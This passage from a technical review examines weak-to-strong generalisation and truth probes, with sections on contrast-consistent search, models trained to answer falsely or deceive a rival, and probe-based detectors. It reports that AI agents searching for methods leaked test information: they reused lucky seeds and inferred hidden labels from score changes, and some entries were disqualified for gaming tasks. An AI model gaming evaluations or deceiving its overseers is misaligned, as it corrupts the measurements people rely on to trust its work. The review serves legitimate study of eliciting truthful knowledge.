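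The result depends on the true direction being one of the main directions in the student's features. Wu and Sahai argue that otherwise extra labels would only move the student between two intermediate levels of accuracy. They also expect the student to imitate its teacher if the teacher's error lies along a moderately prominent direction and there are enough weak labels.

A smaller example from *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) shows which of the teacher's errors the student repeats. Both models predict a number y with mean 0 and variance 1. The student's main feature is y itself. The teacher's main feature mixes y with unrelated noise z, and its best prediction is 0.6y + 0.49z. Its error is therefore 0.4y − 0.49z, which gives a mean squared error of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.

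On the training data, the student reproduces the teacher's labels almost perfectly by memorising the z part with its minor features. Those features contribute almost nothing on new data, so the student predicts about 0.6y there. Its squared error is then 0.16 and the misfit is 0.24, and 0.40 = 0.16 + 0.24, just as in the plane. On the training data the misfit is close to 0, so anyone who measured it there would wrongly expect no gain.

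A student with the same features and training rule as its teacher can still beat it when data is limited. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that this happens if the number of weak labels, m, falls in a middle range. The student's weights can move in only m directions, which may be too few to copy the teacher completely. If m is too small, the student also misses the signal, and if m is too large, it picks up the teacher's noise. When the student has more features than its teacher, whichever is scarcer, labels or features, filters out noise. Extra weak labels then hurt if labels are scarcer and help if features are.

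Stopping training early also filters errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses networks whose first layer keeps its random starting values. When training stops, the student has learned the parts of the teacher's function that are no more complex than the truth, but has barely begun to learn the more complex parts. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study similar networks that use a penalty on large weights instead of early stopping. They prove that the student's error can fall as data increase even if the teacher's doesn't.

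### What the strong model could have learned

The misfit inequality has no term for the teacher's representation. Xue and colleagues compare the two models' representations by recording their activations on the same n examples. They keep each model's main components, the directions in which activations vary enough for a new sample to show the same pattern. They then compute each model's kernel, a table of the dot products of the activations for every pair of examples. A linear model has to give similar answers to examples with very similar activations, so the kernel determines which patterns of labels the model can learn.

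Each kernel gives a matrix P, which takes a list of labels and returns the part that the model can learn. P keeps a share k / (k + r) of each pattern in the labels, where k is the pattern's strength in the kernel and r is the strength of the regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions. If k is 9 times r, the model learns 90% of the pattern.

Suppose y is the list of correct labels. The weak model learns P_w y and misses the rest, (I − P_w)y, where I is the matrix that leaves a list unchanged. The student then copies whatever part of this error it can express. For large samples, Xue and colleagues prove that

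gap to ceiling ≈ |P_s(I − P_w)y|² / n

The gap is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling model's. It consists of what the weak model can't learn but the strong one can. The strong model's ability to learn these patterns doesn't help the student, because training on labels that lack them teaches it to ignore them. In the example above, the labels contain only 0.6y, so the student never recovers the other 0.4y, and all of its gain comes from discarding the noise.

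The formula still contains the correct labels. To remove them, Xue and colleagues calculate the worst case over all possible patterns of labels. They compared this measure with students' actual errors in three sets of experiments, each with one strong model and many weak ones:

| Strong model | Weak models | Part trained | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small molecular models | Final layer | Three molecular properties |
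| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | Final layer | Two sets of ethical judgements |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole model | Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension |

The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in all three, including when training updated all of Qwen-7B's weights, a case the theory doesn't cover. It also tracked the student's error among Qwen's smaller teachers, where the size of the weak model's activations predicted it poorly. This is the best evidence that the theory captures something real about language models. However, the experimenter must choose four settings for the measure, and it ranks teachers for a given student but doesn't predict how accurate that student will be.

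### Drawing out pre-trained knowledge

These accounts keep the student's features fixed, but fine-tuning a whole model usually changes them. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student that learns new features from weak labels. Its artificial images can contain easy signals, like a dog's face, hard ones, like its tail, or both. The teacher is a linear network that can use only the easy signals, so it guesses on images with only hard ones. When an image contains both, the teacher labels it correctly because of the face, and the student can learn about the tail from the same label. This works only if images with both signals are much more common than those with only hard ones.

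With relatively few images, the student fits all the weak labels, including the wrong ones, and whether this does harm depends on exactly how many images it has. With plenty of images, it gets almost every new example right early in training, before it fits the teacher's mistakes. In experiments, training it until it fitted those mistakes lowered its accuracy almost to the teacher's level.

Where the student starts also matters. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a task in which the student must find one direction in a very high-dimensional space. A random starting direction is almost perpendicular to the right one, and the student makes no real progress from there, even with correct labels. Pre-training can place the student close enough for weak labels to move it towards the right direction, until the teacher's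 bias stops further improvement. The proof guarantees this only if the student starts within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the right direction, depending on the network, but in simulations it worked from as far away as about 50 degrees.

Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo language models, saved at different stages of pre-training. Only the later checkpoints beat their weak teachers, and the change was fairly abrupt. Success correlated with how well the model represented concepts as linear directions. That fits the theory, but many abilities improve during pre-training, so the correlation doesn't show that linear directions caused the gain.

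In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) assume that the strong model's pre-training has already narrowed the relevant direction for each task to a small subspace. The number of weakly labelled examples the model needs then grows roughly as s^1.5, where s is the dimension of the subspace, however large the whole space is. Quadrupling s requires about eight times as many examples.

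This describes well how weak labels could draw out latent knowledge, but the theorem assumes that the teacher's direction is already nearly correct. It doesn't guarantee that the student's direction will be more accurate, or that the student will beat its teacher. Awano and Suzuki also prove that their method preserves the strong model's other abilities, while standard fine-tuning damages those with similar directions. The weak labels may not be the reason for this difference, because the two methods also use different training inputs and process the labels differently.

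*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) gives a more pessimistic account of training directly on weak labels. In their analysis, the student can represent its teacher's errors, and training on biased labels leaves the student's bias somewhere between its original bias and the teacher's. They propose instead putting the weak labels in the strong model's prompt as examples, having it write new labels, and training it on those.

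In one example, the goal was for GPT-3.5 to answer like a pirate. The weak teacher, Falcon 7B, got the style right but wrongly named John Wayne as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. When GPT-3.5 answered the question itself, with other pirate answers in its prompt, it kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman. In the theory, this works because the strong model's answers are always blends of things it can already do. They therefore stay within a convex set that contains the correct behaviour but not the teacher's factual errors, which restores the conditions of the misfit inequality.

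### Would a truth probe be a better teacher?

A student improves on its weak teacher when the student's representation makes the truth easy to express and the teacher's errors hard to express. None of these studies trains a student on a truth probe's labels, so applying the theory to such labels is an inference.

The case for the probe is that it may avoid errors in the weak model's outputs that come from how the model answers, such as a tendency to say "yes" or to favor likely-sounding text. A strong model almost certainly represents whether an answer is "yes" and how likely a text sounds, so it can easily learn errors that follow these properties. If the probe avoids such errors, a larger share of the remaining ones will come from gaps in the weak model's knowledge, such as labeling "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. The strong model probably has no simple feature for "facts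 that this small model gets wrong", so it should copy fewer of these errors.

But probes make systematic errors too. If a probe ranks negated statements backwards, its errors depend on the word "not", which any strong model can represent. A linear probe's labels are also a simple function of the weak model's activations. If the two models' activation spaces are linearly related, as some steering methods assume, the strong model can express the probe's score, errors included, as a simple function of its own activations. The student could still benefit from benign overfitting or early stopping, but the misfit inequality would guarantee little or no improvement over the teacher. The weak model's ordinary outputs pass through more of its layers, which might make their errors harder to reproduce.

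A probe that is more accurate than the weak model's outputs could therefore be a worse teacher. In the plane example, the truth is at (1, 0). If the weak model's outputs are at (2, 2) and its probe is at (2.5, 0.5), the probe's squared error is 2.5, half that of the outputs. But the student trained on the probe's labels ends up at (2.5, 0), with a squared error of 2.25, compared with 1 for the student trained on the outputs.

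In the closest experiment, by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, student models did better when a network used the teacher's activations to select which labels to keep. This shows that activations can help, but not why. The selected labels may simply have contained fewer errors, or the remaining errors may also have been harder for the student to learn.

A researcher with some correct labels could test this more directly by subtracting the correct label from the weak model's label for each question, then training a linear probe on the strong model's activations to predict the difference. If the linear probe succeeds on new questions, the strong model can express the weak model's errors and will probably copy them. Running the test on labels from the weak model's outputs, and again on labels from its truth probe, would show which set has errors that are easier to copy. The test would need a fairly large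 set of correct labels, because with too few, the linear probe could fail even when the errors are easy to express.

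## Truth probes inside the strong model, guided by weak labels

If a strong model already represents which answers are true, a probe on its activations could identify them, and the weak model's labels would only have to help find the right direction in activation space. Methods differ in how much weak supervision they use, from a single bit to a label for every training example.

### Contrast-consistent search and its missing sign

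Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a truth direction without labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) start with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and write each one twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No". One version must be true and the other false, but the method has no information about which is which.

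They run both versions through the model and record the activations at the last token. The two versions differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the effect of the last word, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions. A linear probe then converts each activation to a probability that the statement is true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the questions:

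L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could avoid this penalty by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to 0. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01.

But 0.1 and 0.9 also have a loss of 0.01. A probe that calls every true statement false and every false one true is just as consistent and confident as a perfect one, so the loss can't determine which end of the direction means "true". (If the probabilities don't add up to exactly 1, reversing the probe changes the loss slightly, but the change depends on whether they add up to more or less than 1, which has nothing to do with truth.)

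Burns, Ye and colleagues tried both signs on the test set and reported the higher accuracy. This uses correct labels and means the reported accuracy can never fall below 50%. They also describe a way to find the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them is true and the other false. Joining them with "and" should therefore give a false statement, and joining them with "or" a true one, so the false side is the one where the probe puts the "and" statement. This requires a model that represents such combinations well, which the smaller models in earlier experiments didn't always do.

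Weak labels are an easier way to choose the probe's sign. Suppose the probe separates true from false with 80% accuracy, the weak model is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. With the correct sign, they agree on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of questions, and with the wrong sign on 44%. If we choose the sign that agrees with most of the weak labels on 1,000 questions, the chance of getting it wrong is less than 1 in 10,000. Even a very weak supervisor can therefore determine the sign, provided the probe has found the truth.

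It is less clear how often it does. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for prompting and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels, so it closed about a quarter of the gap between prompting and a fully supervised probe. CCS was also less sensitive than prompting to misleading text. When the prompt began with absurd wrong answers, one model's prompted accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, the effect was similar when the prompt began with correct answers, so the extra text may have distracted the model rather than encouraged it to answer falsely.

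The bigger problem is that properties other than truth can satisfy the loss. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) points out that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) inserted the opinion of a character, such as Alice, into the prompt and found that CCS could detect agreement with the character instead of truth. "Alice agrees with this" is true of exactly one answer in each pair, so it passes both tests in the loss.

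If a probe has found Alice's opinion instead of the truth, choosing its sign can't fix it. Weak labels could still help if the experimenter collected several candidate directions and kept the one that agreed most strongly with the labels. With 128 directions and two possible signs for each, there are 256 options, so the choice takes 8 bits of information. That is very little compared with a label for every example, but this method works only if one of the candidates represents the truth and the weak model's mistakes don't correlate with another candidate.

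### Probing after fine-tuning on weak labels

Weak labels can also change the strong model so that the truth becomes easier to read. The original weak-to-strong experiments included a test of this on some of the language tasks, using a linear probe on the strong model's final layer. These are the average accuracies:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original model, using correct labels | 72% |
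| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe using correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60% of the gap between the probe and full fine-tuning, even though some of those labels were wrong. Combining this fine-tuning with a probe was also noticeably more accurate than using the fine-tuned model's own answers. Training had made correct answers easier to separate linearly in the activations, while the model's outputs still reflected some of the teacher's mistakes.

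A likely reason is that the model's answer comes from a linear readout of its final layer, so training on the weak labels has to put the information that predicts them into a form the readout can use. The weak labels are right more often than not, so any information the strong model has about the truth helps predict them. The researchers compare this to earlier work by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which models trained on biased data gave badly biased answers but still had good linear representations of the right concept.

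The final probe used correct labels, so the 78% is not a result for weak supervision alone. The researchers suggest fine-tuning on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then finding it with a simpler probing method. CCS could in principle be that method, with the weak labels used to choose its sign. The experiment probed only the last layer, and truth probes often do better in middle layers, so the 72% for the original model may understate how linearly it represented the concept.

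A different weakness of training the probe itself on weak labels is that the probe can learn the supervisor's mistakes. The same researchers showed this with activations from a single model reading science questions. The weak supervisor was a linear probe that could use only some of the numbers in each activation, and the student was a probe that could use all of them. The student could therefore imitate its supervisor perfectly, and it ended up not much more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers made equally accurate weak labels by randomly flipping correct labels, the student became far more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Both results fit the theory that a student copies the errors it can easily express.

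### Models trained to answer falsely

The main reason to probe a strong model instead of asking it is that it might not answer truthfully. Mallen and Belrose tested probing on 96 "quirky" models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. On one dataset, the models learned to answer Bob's questions as if the largest city in a region were always its capital.

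The best probes trained on Alice's questions mostly continued to give correct answers on Bob's. On average, they recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. When the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, the best method recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79. The floor was 0.53, from a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling was 0.87, from a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's hard questions.

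Probes on middle layers generally tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. Mallen and Belrose therefore choose the earliest layer where a probe has at least 95% of its best above-chance performance on the training questions. For example, if the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, they take the first layer that reaches 0.88. This rule doesn't require examples of the model answering falsely.

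CCS and a related method that takes the main direction of difference between contrast pairs did worse. The table shows how much of the gap each method recovered on Bob's hard questions:

| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 | Not tested |
| Mean difference | 0.69 | Not tested |
| Main direction of difference | 0.54 | 0.36 |
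| CCS | 0.54 | 0.15 |

Methods that use no labels did much worse when they trained on hard questions and untruthful contexts (last column), even though Mallen and Belrose used correct labels to set the sign there. This is discouraging because the supposed advantage of these methods is that they can train on such data, which nobody can label reliably. Mixed wording also hurt performance. On one 7B model, CCS recovered 67% of the gap when every question followed the same template and −1% when the templates varied, while logistic regression on contrast pairs only fell from 87% to 83%.

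Unsupervised probes rarely switched to the model's false answers, and their accuracy on Alice's questions predicted their accuracy on Bob's well. Supervised probes were more accurate but less predictable.

A probe can also help when nobody trusts its answers enough to use them. Mallen and Belrose recorded probe scores from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern of scores was on new questions. This measure distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of about 0.95, without any examples of false answers. A supervisor could send the flagged questions to an expert instead of accepting the strong model's answers.

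*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that a probe trained only on truthful answers can fail completely. A 9B model was trained with rewards to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. A final-layer probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations.

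The first probe had learned to identify the answer the task required, which is always the true one in conversations with allies. In conversations with rivals, the required answer is always the opposite of the true one, so the probe's AUROC for the required answer is 1 minus its AUROC for truth, or 0.994 when the AUROC for truth is 0.006. A researcher who saw only the 0.006 might wrongly conclude that training had erased the truth from the model.

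Testing the probe on more truthful answers doesn't reveal the problem. In a related experiment on an 8B model, two probes were perfect on held-out conversations with allies but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

The perfect score also has limits. The second probe had about twice as much training data as the first, and the prompt stated the secret bit, so the probe may have detected a stored copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, and the probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored at chance up to layer 16 of the 9B model and perfectly only in deeper layers. This makes copying less likely, but that model was instructed to deceive rivals, and did so less reliably than the model trained with rewards.

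Weak labels could be more useful here than they are for setting the sign of a CCS probe. Suppose a weak model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the strong model answers truthfully. On questions that the strong model answers falsely, the weak labels match the truth 70% of the time and the strong model's answer only 30% of the time. Training on a mixture of questions would then favour the truth, even if nobody knew which answers were false. The weak model must be better than chance on the questions that the strong model answers falsely, and the training data must include enough of them. Mallen and Belrose used correct labels throughout, as did *The Truth Was Never Gone*, so neither result shows how well weak labels would work.

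### EleutherAI's negative results

EleutherAI tried to improve weak supervision with probes on the strong model. The weak model was a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong model was Llama 3 8B. EleutherAI trained the probes to predict Qwen's labels from Llama's activations at layer 16 of 32, before any fine-tuning of Llama. One probe was a logistic regression, and the other used k-nearest neighbours, which labelled each example according to the labels of the 50 training examples with the most similar activations.

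The idea was that a heavily constrained probe would learn whatever was most prominent in Llama's activations. If truth is more prominent than Qwen's mistakes, the probe should learn the truth and smooth over the mistakes. EleutherAI used the probes in three ways:

- **Prediction:** the probe answers the test questions itself.
- **Filtering:** the student trains on Qwen's labels after removing the 10% with which the probe disagrees most.
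- **Relabelling:** the student trains on the probe's predictions instead of Qwen's labels.

All three generally did worse than ordinary training on the weak labels. They beat the ordinary student on a few of the 21 datasets but did badly on many others, and some PGRs were so low that EleutherAI left them off its graph. Changing the layer or the strength of the constraint didn't help much. Having the trained student relabel the data for a fresh copy of itself, twice in a row, didn't consistently help either.

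EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. EleutherAI's default training also included the confidence loss, so the strong model was already using some of the information the probe was supposed to add.

Filtering could not have helped much in any case. If 25% of Qwen's labels are wrong, and filtering removes 10% of the data, half of it mislabelled, the error rate falls only to 20/90, or about 22%. The student also loses the questions on which the two models disagree, which may be among the most informative. Relabelling is riskier because the probe learned from Qwen's labels, so relabelling can turn a mistake that Qwen makes only sometimes into a consistent rule that the student learns.

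### A truth direction in a method found by AI agents

The highest scores come from agents that searched for methods automatically. Wen and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Each copy could propose ideas, train models and share results with the others. The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the strong one was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Truth probes fit this task slightly awkwardly, because the better answer isn't necessarily the only true one.

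Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best had a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail:

| Method | Information used besides the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | A truth direction, and consistency when the answers swap places | 0.93 |
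| EM posterior | The strong model's preferences when prompted | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Whether examples with similar activations have the same weak label | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | None, but training starts with the most confident weak labels | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | How much the strong model's loss on each example falls during training | 0.62 |

The first method is the closest to a truth probe guided by weak labels. It works as follows:

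1. The strong model reads each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. A CCS probe at each layer looks for a direction that gives the two orders opposite scores, and the method keeps the layer with the lowest loss.
2. The probe has no sign, so the method chooses the one that agrees with most of the weak labels.
3. Each training example gets a weight. If the probe and the weak label agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is the lower of the two, multiplied by a small number.
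4. The method draws a new training set in which examples with high weights appear more often. The strong model trains on it once, using the weak model's probabilities as targets.
5. The method then makes small random changes to some of the strong model's weights. It tries each change in both directions and moves the model towards whichever makes its answers more confident and more consistent across the two orders.
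6. It repeats the whole process 16 times with different random seeds. To make a prediction, it averages over both orders and over the 16 models, after dropping the most extreme predictions.

For example, suppose the probe's confidence is 0.9, the weak model's is 0.7, and the small number in step 3 is 0.05. If they prefer the same answer, the example's weight is 0.9. If they don't, its weight is 0.035, so it appears about 26 times less often in the new training set.

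The score in step 5 is

consistency × confidence = (1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|

where p is the model's probability that the first answer is better, and p′ is the same probability after the answers swap places. A model that gives 0.9 and then 0.1 scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. One that gives 0.9 and then 0.3 is less consistent and scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. As with CCS, a model that always prefers the worse answer can score just as well, so step 5 depends on the earlier training to point the model in the right direction.

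The weak labels set a sign, determine which examples the model sees most often, and serve as the targets in step 4. This makes it hard to tell how much the truth direction contributes. The agents usually ran ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time), but Wen and colleagues don't report a PGR for this method without the probe.

The other methods suggest that most of the improvement doesn't require the probe. The curriculum uses nothing from inside the strong model, yet its PGR is three times that of the best human-tuned method. Averaging 16 models and both answer orders would probably improve ordinary weak-label training too. To test what the truth direction adds, one ablation could keep all six steps but replace the CCS direction with a random one whose sign is set the same way. Another could take the weights in step 3 from the weak model's confidence alone. Any drop in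 PGR would show the truth direction's contribution.

### Leakage, transfer and the production trial

Some of the PGR may also reflect information that leaked from the test set through the agents' unlimited scored submissions. Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the model that scored highest by luck, and used it to train the next one. Some also worked out a few of the hidden labels from changes in the score. Only extremely strict submission limits stopped this, because under looser limits the agents used their submissions more carefully.

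Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers disqualified entries that gamed the tasks, for instance by running code to see whether it worked instead of predicting the answer. Repeatedly choosing the best seed is harder to correct for.

A fairer test applies a finished method to data that wasn't used to develop it. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code, with some tuning of its settings but no other changes. A second method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the strong model's prompted answers, which were much less accurate for code. These results are good evidence that the agents found more than quirks of one test set. However, the 0.97 and 0.94 may not come from the CCS method, whose reported PGR was 0.93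 on the chat task.

The researchers also tried one method, EM posterior, at production scale on Claude Sonnet 4. It combines two sources of evidence about each label. The first is how strongly the strong model prefers one answer when prompted. The second is the weak label, weighted by an estimate of how often the weak model is wrong on examples of that kind. The method trains the strong model on the combined probabilities, uses the newly trained model to re-estimate the weak model's error rates, and repeats these steps once.

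Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 20% chance of being better, but the weak model prefers A. If the weak model prefers A in 80% of cases where A is better and 40% of cases where it isn't, Bayes' rule gives

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.33

so the method overrules the weak label. If the strong model's preference is close to even, the result is 0.67, and the method follows the weak label.

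In the production trial, the best configuration improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The strong model's preferences on the production data were too slight to correct many labels, as in the second half of the example. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences badly, since they only asked the model to choose between "A" and "B" without reasoning. Anthropic's announcement calls the method used in the trial the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the CCS method would work at that scale.

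### Why the two studies disagree

Probes on the strong model mostly hurt results in EleutherAI's study but were part of a very successful method in the study by Wen and colleagues, even though the two used nearly the same weak model. One important difference is that EleutherAI trained its probes on the weak labels, whereas Wen and colleagues used CCS, which uses the labels only to choose the probe's sign. CCS's mistakes should therefore be less similar to the weak model's.

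This matters because agreement between the weak model and the probe is informative only when they make different mistakes. Suppose the weak model is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the probe is right on 75%. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 52.5% of questions and both are wrong on 7.5%, so the labels they agree on are 52.5/60 = 87.5% accurate. If the probe has learned many of the weak model's mistakes, both might be right on 65% and both wrong on 20%. The labels they agree on would be only 65/85 ≈ 76% accurate.

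EleutherAI's experiments also filtered much more lightly, dropping only about a tenth of the labels on most datasets. The CCS method, by contrast, sharply reduces the weight of every label the probe disagrees with, then continues training without any labels.

The two studies also differ in ways that have little to do with probes. EleutherAI averaged over many tasks and tried a modest number of settings. The agents spent hundreds of hours on one task, with access to test scores, and the 0.93 comes from one of their best methods. The tasks also left different amounts of room for improvement. If ordinary training already elicits most of the strong model's ability on EleutherAI's tasks, a better probe can't add much, while a PGR of 0.23 on the chat task leaves a lot to gain. Running the CCS weighting on EleutherAI's 21 datasets, with the settings fixed in advance, would help separate these explanations.

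### Elicitation on more realistic data

CCS is an example of unsupervised elicitation, which aims to get true answers from a model without labels. Easy-to-hard generalisation instead trains on correct labels for easy questions, with the aim of getting true answers to hard ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual benchmarks make both approaches look better than they are. In those benchmarks, truth is usually the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lack each of these properties and tested prompting methods and probes on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

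The researchers added a competing feature to one solution, chosen at random, in each pair of correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. When the prompt said that a character agreed with the chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to the chosen solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The drop in accuracy therefore seems to depend on how prominent the competing feature is to the model.

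Such features can occur naturally in data. One dataset contained political claims labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even with a prompt about accuracy, nearly every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. The only exceptions were probes that combined many of the main directions of difference between contrast pairs.

Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the maths training data. Compared with a balanced set, CCS did much worse when every solution was correct, but as well or better when every solution was incorrect. The drop may be because every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false when all the solutions are correct, so subtracting each group's average removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". But the same would happen when every solution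 is incorrect, so this can't fully explain the results.

Unequal proportions matter most for detecting rare events. Another task tested whether methods could recognise malicious sequences of computer commands after training on data that was at least 99% safe. The only method to exceed an AUROC of 0.75 was an easy-to-hard probe on the 70B model, trained only on labelled number comparisons. It reached 0.87, but the same method reached only 0.67 on the 8B model. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account by the same authors, adds that performance on this task was already low with balanced data, partly because of features such as answer length.

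The third test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but the methods were about equally confident on both. Some of the unsupervised methods had learned to distinguish maths from politics, and one prompting method marked every liberal answer as correct.

Canavan and colleagues also tried adding labelled easy questions to the CCS loss and combining the scores of many probes. Both helped in some cases, but not reliably.

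Canavan and colleagues didn't test any weak-to-strong methods. For the unsupervised probes, they chose whichever sign had the higher AUROC, so these probes failed even with the best possible sign. A weak supervisor that contributed only the sign could not have done better, so it would have to help choose the direction as well. The researchers also suggest using a weak classifier to estimate which training examples are true and rebalancing the data accordingly, although they warn that competing features could mislead the classifier too.

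Weak labels could also help a user notice that a probe has found political leaning instead of accuracy, which the user can't check directly without correct labels. If political leaning is unrelated to both accuracy and the weak model's mistakes, the probe will agree with the weak labels only about half the time, whichever sign it has, and such unusually low agreement would suggest a problem. But if the weak model also tends to label claims from one side as true, the agreement rate will look normal, and the user will have no reason to doubt the probe.

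## Small models as outside readers of a larger model's text

A small observer model needs only the finished text of an answer from a strong model, so one probe on the observer can check answers from many models. The method works best when the observer also gets a passage to compare the answer with.

### The Grounding Probe

Rathmayr and colleagues built their probe for systems in which a language model answers from retrieved passages. These answers can still contain claims the passages don't support. In RAGTruth, a collection of such answers by six models, human annotators marked every unsupported stretch of text. In the test portion, they found unsupported text in 9% of GPT-4's answers and 56% of Mistral 7B's.

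The Grounding Probe scores an answer as follows:

1. The observer reads the passages, the question and the answer in one pass.
2. The method takes the activations at a middle layer and averages them over the answer's tokens. It ignores the tokens of the passages and question. These come before the answer, so their activations are the same whatever the answer says.
3. It rescales each number in the averaged vector, then projects the vector onto the 512 directions in which the training data vary most.
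4. Logistic regression converts the 512 numbers into a probability that the answer contains something unsupported.

The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 annotated answers and tested it on 2,700 others. At every layer they tried, averaging over the answer gave an AUROC at least 0.07 higher than reading a single token. This makes sense for long answers, where the only error could be anywhere in the text. Using the final layer instead of a middle one lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08.

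The projection stops the probe from memorising its training data. Without it, the probe on a 14B observer had an AUROC of 0.9995 on the training answers but only 0.801 on the test answers. The projection raised the test AUROC to 0.894. The 512 directions are not essential, since a carefully chosen penalty on large weights worked slightly better. Rathmayr and colleagues kept the projection because it needs no tuning.

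Probes on the observers had test AUROCs ranging from 0.879 with a 3B observer to 0.894 with the 14B one. The researchers also asked each observer directly whether any part of the answer was unsupported, and used its probability of "Yes" as the score. This did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728. Probing beat asking by at least 0.166 for every observer.

That comparison favours the probe. Rathmayr and colleagues wrote only one prompt and didn't tune it. It seems not to have suited the Llama observer, since its score of 0.418 is worse than guessing. The probe also learned from 15,090 labelled answers, while the prompt used none. LettuceDetect, a 396-million-parameter text classifier trained on the same annotations, is a better baseline. Its AUROC was 0.864, only 0.030 below the best probe's. Much of the probe's advantage over prompting may therefore come from the labels, rather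 than from knowledge that the observer has but doesn't express.

The probe and LettuceDetect make somewhat different mistakes, however, and averaging their scores raised the AUROC to 0.924. Probing may be less useful on the model that wrote the text. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that output confidence detected a model's own errors better than activation probes did in all six models it tested above 410 million parameters.

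### Results for different writers

A supervisor needs the probe to work on writers stronger than the observer. These are the results for each writer, using the 14B observer:

| Writer | Answers with unsupported content | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 |
| Llama-2 70B | 38.0% | 0.865 |
| Llama-2 13B | 46.0% | 0.916 |
| Llama-2 7B | 50.2% | 0.842 |
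| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.886 |

The average over individual writers is 0.857, lower than the 0.894 for all the answers together. When answers from different writers are mixed, some comparisons are between an unsupported answer by Mistral and a supported one by GPT-4. A probe can rank such a pair correctly just by detecting which model wrote each answer. The average over individual writers is therefore the better guide for someone supervising a single strong model.

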